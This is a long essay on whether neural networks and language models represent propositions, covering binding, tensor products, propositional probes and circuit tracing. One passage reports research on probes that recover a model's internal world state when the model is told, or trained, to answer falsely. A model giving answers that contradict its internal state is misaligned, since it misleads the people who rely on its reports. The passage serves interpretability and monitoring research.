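P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) describes sentences that are true or false without being about any particular thing. In "it is raining", the word "it" doesn't name anything. The sentence places a feature, rain, here and now. Strawson imagined people using "cat" in the same way. They would say "cat again" both when a cat came back and when a different one arrived, without distinguishing the two cases.

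If "a cat is present" is about one animal that could leave and return, this use of "cat" fits the cat unit better than that sentence. The unit may fire equally for one cat or two, and whether the same cat stays or another replaces it. To show that a network represents *a cat* in the more demanding sense, researchers would need evidence that it counts cats or keeps track of one that goes behind a sofa.

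In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp argues that maps can be accurate or inaccurate, and can support reasoning, without having the parts of a sentence. A map's marks stand for places, and the distances between marks stand for distances between places. Maps allow recombination, since anyone who can draw the church north of the pond can also draw it south of the pond. But an ordinary map has no simple way to show that the church is either north or south of the pond. Chalmers counts the map-like states of mice and bees as what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, because such states can be true or false even if their contents aren't structured like sentences.

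Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find routes they have never been asked for. Only one can make a new map from reports about the fifteen possible connections in a new environment, and no question about the old environment would reveal this difference. Success at using a map is therefore weak evidence that a network could represent the same places connected differently, which is the kind of flexibility that interested Evans.

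### Whether structure differs from detection

Philosophers call a map a structural representation because relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it represents. According to Artiga (2026), Gualtiero Piccinini sees an emerging consensus that representation in cognitive explanation is best understood this way. This view is attractive partly because maps seem to avoid Ramsey's complaint about firing pins.

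But the thermostat's strip also mirrors the order of the temperatures, since it bends further at 70 degrees than at 65, and further at 65 than at 60. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) argue that structural representations still differ from detectors, because the resemblance itself helps cause success. For example, the less a map resembles the city, the more often its user gets lost. Andrew Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro (2020) reply that the difference is only one of degree. The thermostat supports their reply, since it would not control the heating properly if its strip bent further at 60 than at 70. Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that even structural representations do not answer Ramsey's complaint.

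A narrower definition gives researchers something to test. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, holds that structural representation requires computations to act directly on the relations between vehicles. Shea similarly distinguishes structural representation from mere organization. When similar firing rates represent similar numbers, the arrangement can be useful for addition, but that doesn't mean the difference between two rates represents anything.

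Suppose a network's activation vectors for cities A, B and C are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between the vectors are 3 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 5 for B and C, which match the real distances in hundreds of kilometres. A researcher can read a map off these vectors even if the network looks up each distance separately. To test whether the network uses the geometry, the researcher can move C to (3, 4), which puts it 5 from A and 4 from B. If the network's answers about those two distances change to match, and its answer about A and B stays the same, that is good evidence that later layers compute with the relations between the vectors.

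### Perception without propositions

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception can be accurate or inaccurate without having propositional content. On his view, a perception is more like the phrase "that brown cat" than the sentence "that is a brown cat". It picks out a particular thing and attributes properties to it, but doesn't assert anything about it.

Burge distinguishes perceiving from mere sensing by looking for perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent the same property of a thing while its effect on the senses changes. A cat twice as far away produces an image half as tall, but we still see it as the same size. A unit that fires for cats at every distance doesn't show constancy of size, because it may ignore size. A state that tracked the cat's real size as its image grew and shrank would be better evidence of constancy.

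### Representing structure and having it

A content can have structure that its vehicle lacks. One lantern in a church tower can mean, by agreement, that the soldiers are coming by land, although no part of the lantern stands for the soldiers. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* warns against relying too much on public signals like this, because parts of a cognitive system respond mechanically to one another instead of interpreting messages. The lantern example also doesn't explain how a unit in a neural network could acquire such a content.

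Colin Klein applies the distinction to language models in *Represented Structure versus Representational Structure* (2026). In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, he argues that these models can represent complex structures, such as causal or grammatical ones, but that their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours. An earlier draft, *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025), gives a detailed argument about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps one activation vector for each token of a text and updates these vectors from layer to layer.

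Klein identifies a format by the operations it allows and what they leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has one, and a tree has both order and branches. If the rows of a matrix X are the token vectors and P reorders the rows, then a transformer T in which every position can draw on every other satisfies T(PX) = P·T(X). Reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. Without information about position, "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" would produce the same three vectors in a different order. Designers therefore add that information to each vector, roughly (cats, 0), (eat, 1), (fish, 2). The model then represents word order, although the basic format is still unordered.

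In many language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones. This gives the positions an order, but Klein thinks it also makes anything richer than a list unlikely. "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant" start with the same two words, though "fish" is a verb in one and a noun in the other. The vector at "fish" is the same in both, because later words can't change it. Klein admits this isn't conclusive, since later positions could carry information about the whole structure so far, but he sees no obvious mechanism for it. Yet ordinary computers store trees in memory that is just a sequence of numbered cells, so a simple format doesn't rule out a richer one built on top of it.

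An interpreter can also assign structure too freely. In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) treat each vector as referring to an object and each position in it as standing for a property. The vector (5, 0) attributes to its object one property with value 5 and another with value 0. Every vector therefore has something like a subject and predicates, but Giunti and Garavaglia say their framework presupposes that the vectors represent objects and doesn't explain why they do.

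### What each position requires of a network

| Position | What researchers would need to show | The cat unit in a plain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible worlds | Conditions under which the state is correct | Passes if its role settles which firings are errors |
| Feature-placing | Those conditions, with a place and time that the input can supply | Passes, as "cat here" |
| Structural representation, on Mallory's definition | Later layers compute with relations between vehicles | Fails, since the network uses only the unit's own activation |
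| Burge on perception | The state attributes a property to a particular thing and tracks it as the image changes | Firing for cats isn't enough |
| Evans on thought | Separate abilities to represent things and properties, which the network can recombine | Fails |
| Language of thought | Vehicles with meaningful parts in a grammatical arrangement | Fails |

Researchers can't tell whether a network meets Evans's demand by testing it on photographs of one cat at a time, because a single number for *cat* is enough to label them all correctly. They need scenes with at least two things in them, where each property could belong to either one.

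## Testing whether a network joins properties to the right objects

Imagine a set of pictures that each contain one square and one circle. Each shape is red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. A network has a unit that is 1 if the picture contains any red and 0 otherwise, and a second unit that does the same for blue. It may also have units for *square* and *circle*, but those are always 1.

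| Picture | Red unit | Blue unit | Is the square red? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue square, red circle | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue square, blue circle | 0 | 1 | No |

The two pictures with both colours produce identical activity, so no probe that reads only these units can tell them apart, however powerful it is. A probe for "the square is red" still reaches an accuracy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. It is always right about the pictures with a single colour, which make up half the set, and it is right about one of the other two because it has to give the same answer for both.

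The units also carry half a bit of information about whether the square is red. Our uncertainty is 1 bit before we look at them. Afterwards it is zero if only one unit is on and still 1 bit if both are, so it averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits.

Neither number shows that the network represents that the square is red, because both depend entirely on pictures with only one colour. The probe does no better than chance on pictures where it matters which shape has which colour. If 90% of the pictures had a single colour, it would still be right 95% of the time overall.

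The units lack binding, which joins a property to the object that has it. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that avoids this error. They subtract the information that the activations Z carry about which properties are present (F) from the information they carry about which objects are present (O), which gives I(O;Z) − I(F;Z). There are four equally likely pictures, so a network that always distinguished them would carry 2 bits about the objects. The colours present account for 1.5 of those bits, which leaves 0.5 bits for binding. Our two units carry 1.5 bits about the objects and 1.5 about the colours, so they score zero.

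### Combination units and tensor products

The simplest remedy is to give each combination, such as *red square*, its own unit. Four units are enough here, but ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten textures would need 10,000, compared with 40 if each property had its own unit. The unit for a combination that never occurred in training would also have learned nothing.

Paul Smolensky proposed a more efficient method in 1990, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems*. The network multiplies a vector for each role by a vector for its filler and adds up the products. We can treat the shapes as roles and the colours as fillers, with *square* = (0.6, 0.8), *circle* = (0.8, −0.6), *red* = (1, 0) and *blue* = (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a shape's vector by the whole colour vector gives one row of a small grid. For a red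 square and a blue circle, the two grids add up to one with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). For a blue square and a red circle, the rows are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

To find the colour of the square, we multiply the first row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then add them. The first scene gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue. No single number in the grid stands for "red square". With vectors of 100 numbers for people and for foods, a grid of 10,000 numbers can hold pairings among a thousand people and a thousand foods, where combination units would number a million. This method recovers the colour exactly only if the role vectors are at right angles, as they are here, or independent enough for the network to separate them. The grids also grow with each level of nesting, so "Ann thinks that Pete loves jam" needs a larger one than "Pete loves jam".

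### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Smolensky was partly answering *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were a poor theory of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. We would expect this if the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements and thinking consists of operations that respond to the arrangement. But a network in which *John*, *loves* and *Mary* are simply active together can't distinguish the two thoughts, which is the same problem we saw with the red and blue units. Adding a unit for the whole thought that John loves Mary would not explain systematicity, because a network could have that unit and lack the one for Mary loving John.

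They expected the reply that a network could be given structured representations. They said such a network would only implement a symbol system, as transistors do, and the symbol system would explain the thinking.

Tensor products were meant to avoid both sides of this dilemma, since the constituents can be recovered from the vehicle but aren't separate parts of it. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that absent constituents can't cause anything. That same year, David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed encodings of active sentences into encodings of passive ones without unpacking them first, which suggests that a process can respond to structure even when the constituents aren't separate parts. Kenneth Aizawa later argued that symbol systems don't explain systematicity either, because a grammar can allow "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

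Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether a network represents a proposition, because a network that merely implements a symbol system still has structured representations. To judge the matter, we need to know whether a trained network has such representations, and in 1990 nobody could yet examine the inside of one that handled ordinary language.

### Binding vectors in language models

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. The pairings were made up for the experiment, so the models couldn't have stored them in their weights and had to keep them in their activations.

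Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag to each word's activation vector, and that words that belong together get matching tags:

- Alice: f(Alice) + e₀, and France: g(France) + a₀
- Bob: f(Bob) + e₁, and Thailand: g(Thailand) + a₁

Here f and g give the part of the vector that depends on the word, e₀ and e₁ are the tags for names, and a₀ and a₁ are the tags for countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

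Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over many texts with different countries, which cancelled out the parts due to particular words. They then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the answer that fits the original text.

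| Change to the activations | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Random change of the same size to the countries | 98 | 100 |

The "swap both" row is the most informative. Either swap alone ruins the answers, but making both causes the pairs to match again. If the swaps were just damaging the activations, making both should have been even worse.

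The tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, tags estimated from the same task gave 88%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task about short biographies gave 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested. They also found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

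This is good evidence of the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked, because one component encodes which words go together and can be changed without changing the words. They could still reply that the design doesn't guarantee this structure. The smaller models didn't show the mechanism, so training seems to produce it only sometimes.

Adding tags works only because each word keeps its own vector. If the model added all the vectors together, red with tag 0 and blue with tag 1 would give the same total as red with tag 1 and blue with tag 0. A single summary vector therefore needs some other method. Huang and colleagues tested vision transformers, which keep a vector for each patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it. The binding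 information in the summary vector was mostly quadratic, so a probe has to multiply activations together to read it, as one would expect with something like a tensor product. A researcher who probed only the summary vector would conclude that the network binds badly, although the patch vectors in the same layer contain the missing information.

### Longer lists and crowded pictures

Most early experiments on binding used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The prevailing view was that a model finds the answer by position. On this view, a model asked who loves pie identifies that pie was in the second pair, then retrieves the name from that pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed texts for which this hypothesis and two others predict different outputs.

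In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters copy the activations at the last word from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first. If those activations carry the position "second pair", the output should be "jam". If they carry the name Ann, it should be "ale", which she loves in the first text. If they carry a direct pointer to the answer, it should be "pie". If they carry nothing relevant, it should still be "tea".

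All three kinds of signal affected the output. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the output near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle, where many of the other outputs came from neighbouring groups. A model that combined the three signals matched the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. So a language model that scores perfectly with two people may not keep the pairs apart with twenty, and if it does, it may use a different method.

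Models that take images as well as text have more trouble. In one experiment that Huang and colleagues describe, a model's descriptions of a scene got steadily worse as more of the objects in it shared features. Another model was asked about one cell of a puzzle grid and combined shapes from two neighbouring cells, reporting a triangle with an X inside. It made far fewer such errors when the researchers cut the grid into separate images.

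Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, joins properties to objects. To describe an object, the model first works out where the object is and then uses that location to retrieve its colour and shape. Location links properties to objects in pictures, as tags do in text. Using pictures with four objects, Assouel and colleagues swapped the parts of the activations that mark two objects' locations, then asked for the colour of one of them. In the layers that retrieve features, the swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model give the other object's colour. They also traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

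*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to point at objects one at a time, by giving their coordinates, eliminated its binding errors on the new tasks. The paper compares this to human vision, which seems to avoid mixing objects up by attending to them in turn.

### Reading facts about a described world

If a network joins properties to the right objects, researchers should be able to read whole facts from it, and not just which objects and properties the text mentions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to do this, using BART and T5, which are small by present standards. The networks read two kinds of text. One lists the coloured liquids in several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other comes from a text adventure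 game with doors, chests and keys. After each text, a linear probe had to label propositions like "the chest is empty" as true or false, or in the game as unknown. The text often doesn't state the answer. For example, a chest may be empty because someone took the key out of it.

| Method | Beakers: one object fully right (%) | Beakers: whole situation right (%) | Game: one object fully right (%) | Game: whole situation right (%) |
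|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The scores for single objects make the probe look much more accurate than it is, because most objects don't change. The probe beats the baselines but seldom gets every beaker right.

Li and colleagues also checked where the network stored the facts. A probe could read a beaker's contents from the words that introduced that beaker, but hardly at all from the words for another one. In the game, however, a probe that read an object's state from mentions of a different object was only one to three points worse than one that used mentions of the object itself. The facts about a game object were therefore not confined to the words for it.

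Their intervention was more persuasive. They ran T5 on one text in which someone drains the first beaker and on another in which someone drains the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second run into the first. No text had produced this combined state, in which both beakers should count as empty. After the change, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the original runs.

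Later results on keeping track of changes are mixed. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged such models by their predictions instead of by probes, and concluded that they either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects in seven boxes, and found that the activations at the last word don't consistently encode what is in all the boxes. It also warns that its accuracy measure can make a probe look better than it is, because if each box holds three objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right for 18 of the 21 objects.

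### Propositional probes

Li and colleagues trained their probes on whole propositions, but Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) assemble propositions from parts in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. At each word, separate probes detect names, countries, foods and occupations. For each country, food or occupation detected, the method picks the name most strongly bound to it. If the probes detect "Greg" and "Italy" and the two are bound, the method outputs the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

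Feng and colleagues measured how strongly two words are bound. They first erased the binding in a text about two people by moving both tags to their midpoint, which reduced the model's answers about who lived where to chance. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name's activations and one to a country's, that together restored the right answer. The 50 directions that did this best, out of 5,120, form what they call the binding subspace. When they swapped two names' activations within this subspace, the countries in the model's answers were swapped too, even for texts with three people, which shows that the model uses the information the probe detects.

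Each test text gave a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people, making six propositions. The researchers trained the probes only on plain English sentences, but also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes' output with the answers the model gave when asked directly. The model was a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The score is the number of propositions that the output shares with the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. The percentage in brackets is how often all six were right.

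| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 1.00 (100%) | 0.99 (97%) |
| Stories | 0.98 (93%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 (40%) | 0.78 (26%) |
| Plain sentences, model told to answer the opposite | 0.49 (7%) | 0.99 (98%) |
| Stories, model told to answer the opposite | 0.48 (4%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 (0%) | 0.68 (9%) |

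When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the score on plain sentences fell to 0.33. A method would get the same score if it found every name, country, food and occupation but assigned all the countries, foods and occupations to one person. Three of its six propositions would be right, and its list and the correct list would contain nine different propositions between them, giving a score of 3/9. The random version detects all the parts, like our red and blue units, but never gets a whole text right.

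The last three rows are the most useful for monitoring a model, because the probes keep working when the model's answers are unreliable. This is less surprising for the model told to answer the opposite, since it needs the right answer in order to avoid it. The model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish is a harder case, and the probes got all six propositions right only 9% of the time. In a further test, the model tended to assign genders to occupations by stereotype even when the text contradicted the stereotype. The probes showed much less of this bias, but still some, which suggests that part of the error happens when the model binds genders to occupations and not only when it answers.

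The method is limited in scope. With three people, the measure of binding didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The probes can detect only a fixed list of names and attributes. They also don't detect the relation between a person and an attribute. The experimenter fixes it in advance, so a country always means "lives in" and a food always means "likes to eat". If a story said that Greg had left Italy for good, the method could at best detect that Greg and Italy belong together, and the experimenter's rule would turn that into "Greg lives in Italy".

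### What sparse autoencoders would need

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of active features. For a red square and a blue circle, the list might be *red*, *blue*, *square* and *circle*, which would also be the list for a blue square and a red circle. Applying the autoencoder to each word or image patch separately gives some information about which properties belong to which objects. But in "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand", the features at "Alice" and at "France" are in different lists, and nothing in the lists has to connect them.

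Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to whole propositions. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. Ten thousand people and ten thousand places already give 100 million propositions about who lives where, about three times the number of features in the largest autoencoder used on that model. That autoencoder had features for only slightly more than half of London's boroughs.

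Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with binding probes. Such a method would first have to pick out which features are concepts. The sycophancy feature, for example, is active when the model flatters someone, but a system can flatter without thinking about flattery. The method would then need a measure of binding that works for any pair of features, not just names and countries. It would also have to identify the relation and the role each thing has in it, because "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" join the same three concepts. Finally, swapping two bindings should change the model's answers in the way expected from the propositions the method assembled.

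### Negation, quantifiers and supposition

Even a perfect method for finding which properties are bound to which objects would miss much of what propositions can express. "Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg doesn't live in Italy" both connect Greg with Italy, and none of the texts that Feng and colleagues used contained a denial. Negation is a particular problem for models that handle images, many of which tend to treat negated statements as affirmative, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Li and colleagues' probe could label a proposition false, but that label is the probe's output and doesn't show that the network itself has a component for *not* that it can apply to one proposition without applying it to another.

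Quantifiers like "every", "some" and "no" are harder still, because there may be no particular object to bind the property to. "Someone here lives in Italy" doesn't specify who. "Every child stroked a cat" is true whether the children all stroked the same cat or each stroked a different one. Li and colleagues note that their tasks involve no interesting quantification. A network might represent "everyone lives in Italy" by binding Italy to each person mentioned so far, but then it should make mistakes about anyone the text introduces later.

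Binding also doesn't show whether the network treats the content as true. "Greg lives in Italy", "If Greg lives in Italy, he pays tax there" and "Laura thinks that Greg lives in Italy" all join Greg to Italy in the same way, but only the first is a claim that he lives there. Researchers could give a model many such sets of sentences and look for a state that differs between the first kind and the others while the binding stays the same. They would then need to alter that state and see whether the model stops relying on Greg living in Italy to answer other questions, such as which language he hears in the shops.

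## Whether representing a proposition requires drawing inferences from it

A parrot can be trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a person would, but many philosophers would say that only the person judges that something is red. The argument for this goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, who held in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that even the simplest report of what we see depends on knowing many other things. Robert Brandom developed the argument in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), and he often uses the parrot as an example.

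Both the parrot and the person reliably respond to red things differently from other things. Reliable responses of this kind are very common, and land mines and thermostats that turn the furnace on at 60 degrees have them too. But the person also grasps what follows from "That's red", such as that the thing is coloured, and what it rules out, such as that the thing is green. The parrot draws no conclusion from its own words and would see no conflict in adding "That's green".

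Brandom (2018) defines propositional content as what can serve as both a premise and a conclusion in reasoning. By this standard, the cat unit in a plain classifier doesn't represent that a cat is present, however accurate it is, because no part of the network uses the unit's activity to infer that an animal is present.

One reason to accept the standard is that inference helps to settle what a response is about. The parrot's words occur with red objects, the light they reflect and the resulting activity in the eye, so correlation alone doesn't settle which of these the words are about. The person also draws conclusions about the object, such as that it will still be red after she looks away. Inference also distinguishes having a heart from having kidneys, even though the same animals have both, because only having a heart is a reason to expect a pulse. Another reason is that making a claim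 commits the speaker to something. If nothing followed from a state and nothing conflicted with it, it would be hard to say how calling it false differed from saying that it had an unusual cause.

These inferences don't have to be logically valid. Sellars called a step like "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" a material inference. It is a good inference because of what "west" and "east" mean, and it doesn't need a general rule as an extra premise.

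### Davidson's dog

Donald Davidson reached a stronger conclusion in *Rational Animals* (1982). He discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. It is natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight?

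Davidson argued that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they need soil and water. No single one of these is essential, but if a creature had none of them, we would have no reason to say its belief was about a *tree*.

Davidson argued that a believer must have the idea of being mistaken. Someone who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, and Davidson took surprise to involve realising that what one believed was false. He thought that only creatures who communicate in language could have this idea, and concluded that dogs have no beliefs.

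That last step has persuaded fewer people than the argument about trees. A dog can be startled by an empty bowl and look elsewhere without thinking about its earlier thoughts. Colin Allen's condition is that an animal detect and learn from some of its own errors. This keeps the connection with mistakes but does not require language.

### Animals, infants and holism

Animals without language also seem to draw inferences. One test uses two pairs of cups. An experimenter hides a sticker in one cup of each pair, behind a screen, and then shows that one of the four cups is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the untouched pair has an even chance of holding one. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey reported in 2016 that children tend to choose the certain cup from the age of three, but not at two and a half. In 2019, Irene Pepperberg, Mody, Carey and others reported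 that a grey parrot called Griffin had passed a version of the test.

Griffin had learned some English words, so his success doesn't show that language makes no difference. The younger children are an equal problem for a strict view. They can say that a cup is empty, so failing at one kind of inference can't mean that they represent no propositions.

Brandom can reply that he is describing a kind of understanding he calls sapience, not the awareness we share with many animals. This makes his view easier to accept, but it also makes the dispute partly about words. A frog's state may be capable of being wrong, as some of the theories of content imply, without being something the frog could use as a reason.

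Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection in *Holism* (1992). If all the inferences someone draws help determine what they think, then a vet and a child, who draw different conclusions from "that's a cat", never share the thought that a cat is present. Nor could anyone change their mind about a proposition, because the change would leave them thinking about a different proposition. Similarly, any training step that changed one of a network's inferences about cats would change the content of all its states about cats.

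One could say that only some inferences count, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". This requires a principled way to choose them, and W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can draw a clear line between what belongs to a word's meaning and what is just widely believed. One could instead say that two people's contents only have to be similar. Fodor and Lepore answered that we need some shared contents before we can measure how similar the others are.

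Someone testing a network can avoid most of this by separating what a state is about from whether it represents that something is the case. Perhaps a state's history or function makes it about cats, and inference is needed only for it to represent *that* a cat is present. To represent that, it would be enough for the state to support some appropriate conclusions, so two networks could draw different conclusions from the same content, as the vet and the child do.

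### Inference or one more trained response

A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" whenever it has said "red". This looks like just another trained response, and teaching it to say "not green" as well would only add one more. So we need a way to distinguish an inference from a longer chain of associations.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific steps between representations from steps that are not content-specific. A step is faithful to the representations' contents if true inputs lead to outputs that are true, or at least likely to be. It is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents involved. For example, someone may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without ever thinking that dogs bark. This habit works because dogs do bark, and it can't be used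 to draw conclusions about parrots.

Other steps, which Shea calls non-content-specific, work whatever the contents are. "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" together imply that Abe flies. Someone who can make this inference should also be able to conclude that Oleg is skittish from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat", even if they have never heard of meerkats. These steps don't require variables like *x*, because the procedure can operate directly on representations of Abe or Oleg.

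Most steps in an image classifier seem to be content-specific, in that different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes. Shea's distinction is about patterns of activation and what they represent, so it applies even though every unit does the same arithmetic. He notes evidence that some parts of language models perform more general operations, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

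Content-specific steps count as inference as well as general ones. Shea thinks human concepts take part in both kinds, and Sellars's step from west to east is content-specific. The parrot's "red" falls short because it leads to the same next word every time. A person can use "that's red" to conclude that the traffic has to stop or that the tomato is ripe, depending on what else she knows and what she is trying to find out. A researcher can therefore test whether changing one state in a network appropriately changes several different conclusions, and whether the state combines with new premises. Success with invented names or unfamiliar facts is especially useful evidence, because the network can't have learned the answer in advance.

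### Whether a network has separate beliefs

A belief can serve as a premise on one occasion and play no part on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume that he may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and that there is normally a right answer about which he used.

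William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used this example in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) and argued that for one kind of neural network there would be no right answer. Their network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged "Cats have legs" correctly, although that proposition was not in its training set.

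In this network, each weight contributes to the answers about many propositions. No part of it stores only "Dogs have fur", so the researchers held that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief affected a given answer. They then trained network B on the same list plus one more proposition. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not point to any part of B that held the extra belief. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs of the kind that common sense describes.

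One reply was that the belief is the network's pattern of activation. When network A processed "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units had activations of 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, and other propositions produced other patterns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon answered that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them, but the pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence. Another possible reply is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They answered that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

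Andy Clark replied in 1990 that we shouldn't expect to find beliefs by inspecting a network's weights. Networks with very different weights can group their inputs in similar ways, and statistical analysis of their activations can reveal what the networks have in common. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel built a network as a counterexample, to show that representations stored in the same connections need not all be causally active together.

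Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that discovering a hidden system of separate encodings would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers can now test for such encodings by experiment. In a language model, they can look for one intermediate state that contributes to an answer, replace it, and see whether the answer changes as it would if the model had started from a different premise. This tests only active states, whereas their 1990 argument was mainly about beliefs stored in the weights.

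### Two-step recall

A language model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, or by first working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) investigated which method Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses.

The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret and graphs which features influence which. The substitute only approximates the original, so the graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by altering the original model's activations. In the Dallas example, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas, but also a direct path between the two. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features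 for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

So the model doesn't rely entirely on the shortcut. It has an intermediate state whose value can be changed, and it can use the new value even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. The experiment therefore shows more than a link from one city's name to another's. Each step could still be an association, since the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California presumably appears many times in the training data.

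Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many more cases with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in a layer's activations that tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later. The method estimates J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final,t′)/∂h(ℓ,t)], where h(ℓ,t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t. J(ℓ) is the average effect of a small change in h(ℓ,t) on the last layer's activations at the same or a later position t′. Averaging over 1,000 texts reduces effects peculiar to any one of them. Combining J(ℓ) with the matrix that turns last-layer activations into token scores gives one direction per token.

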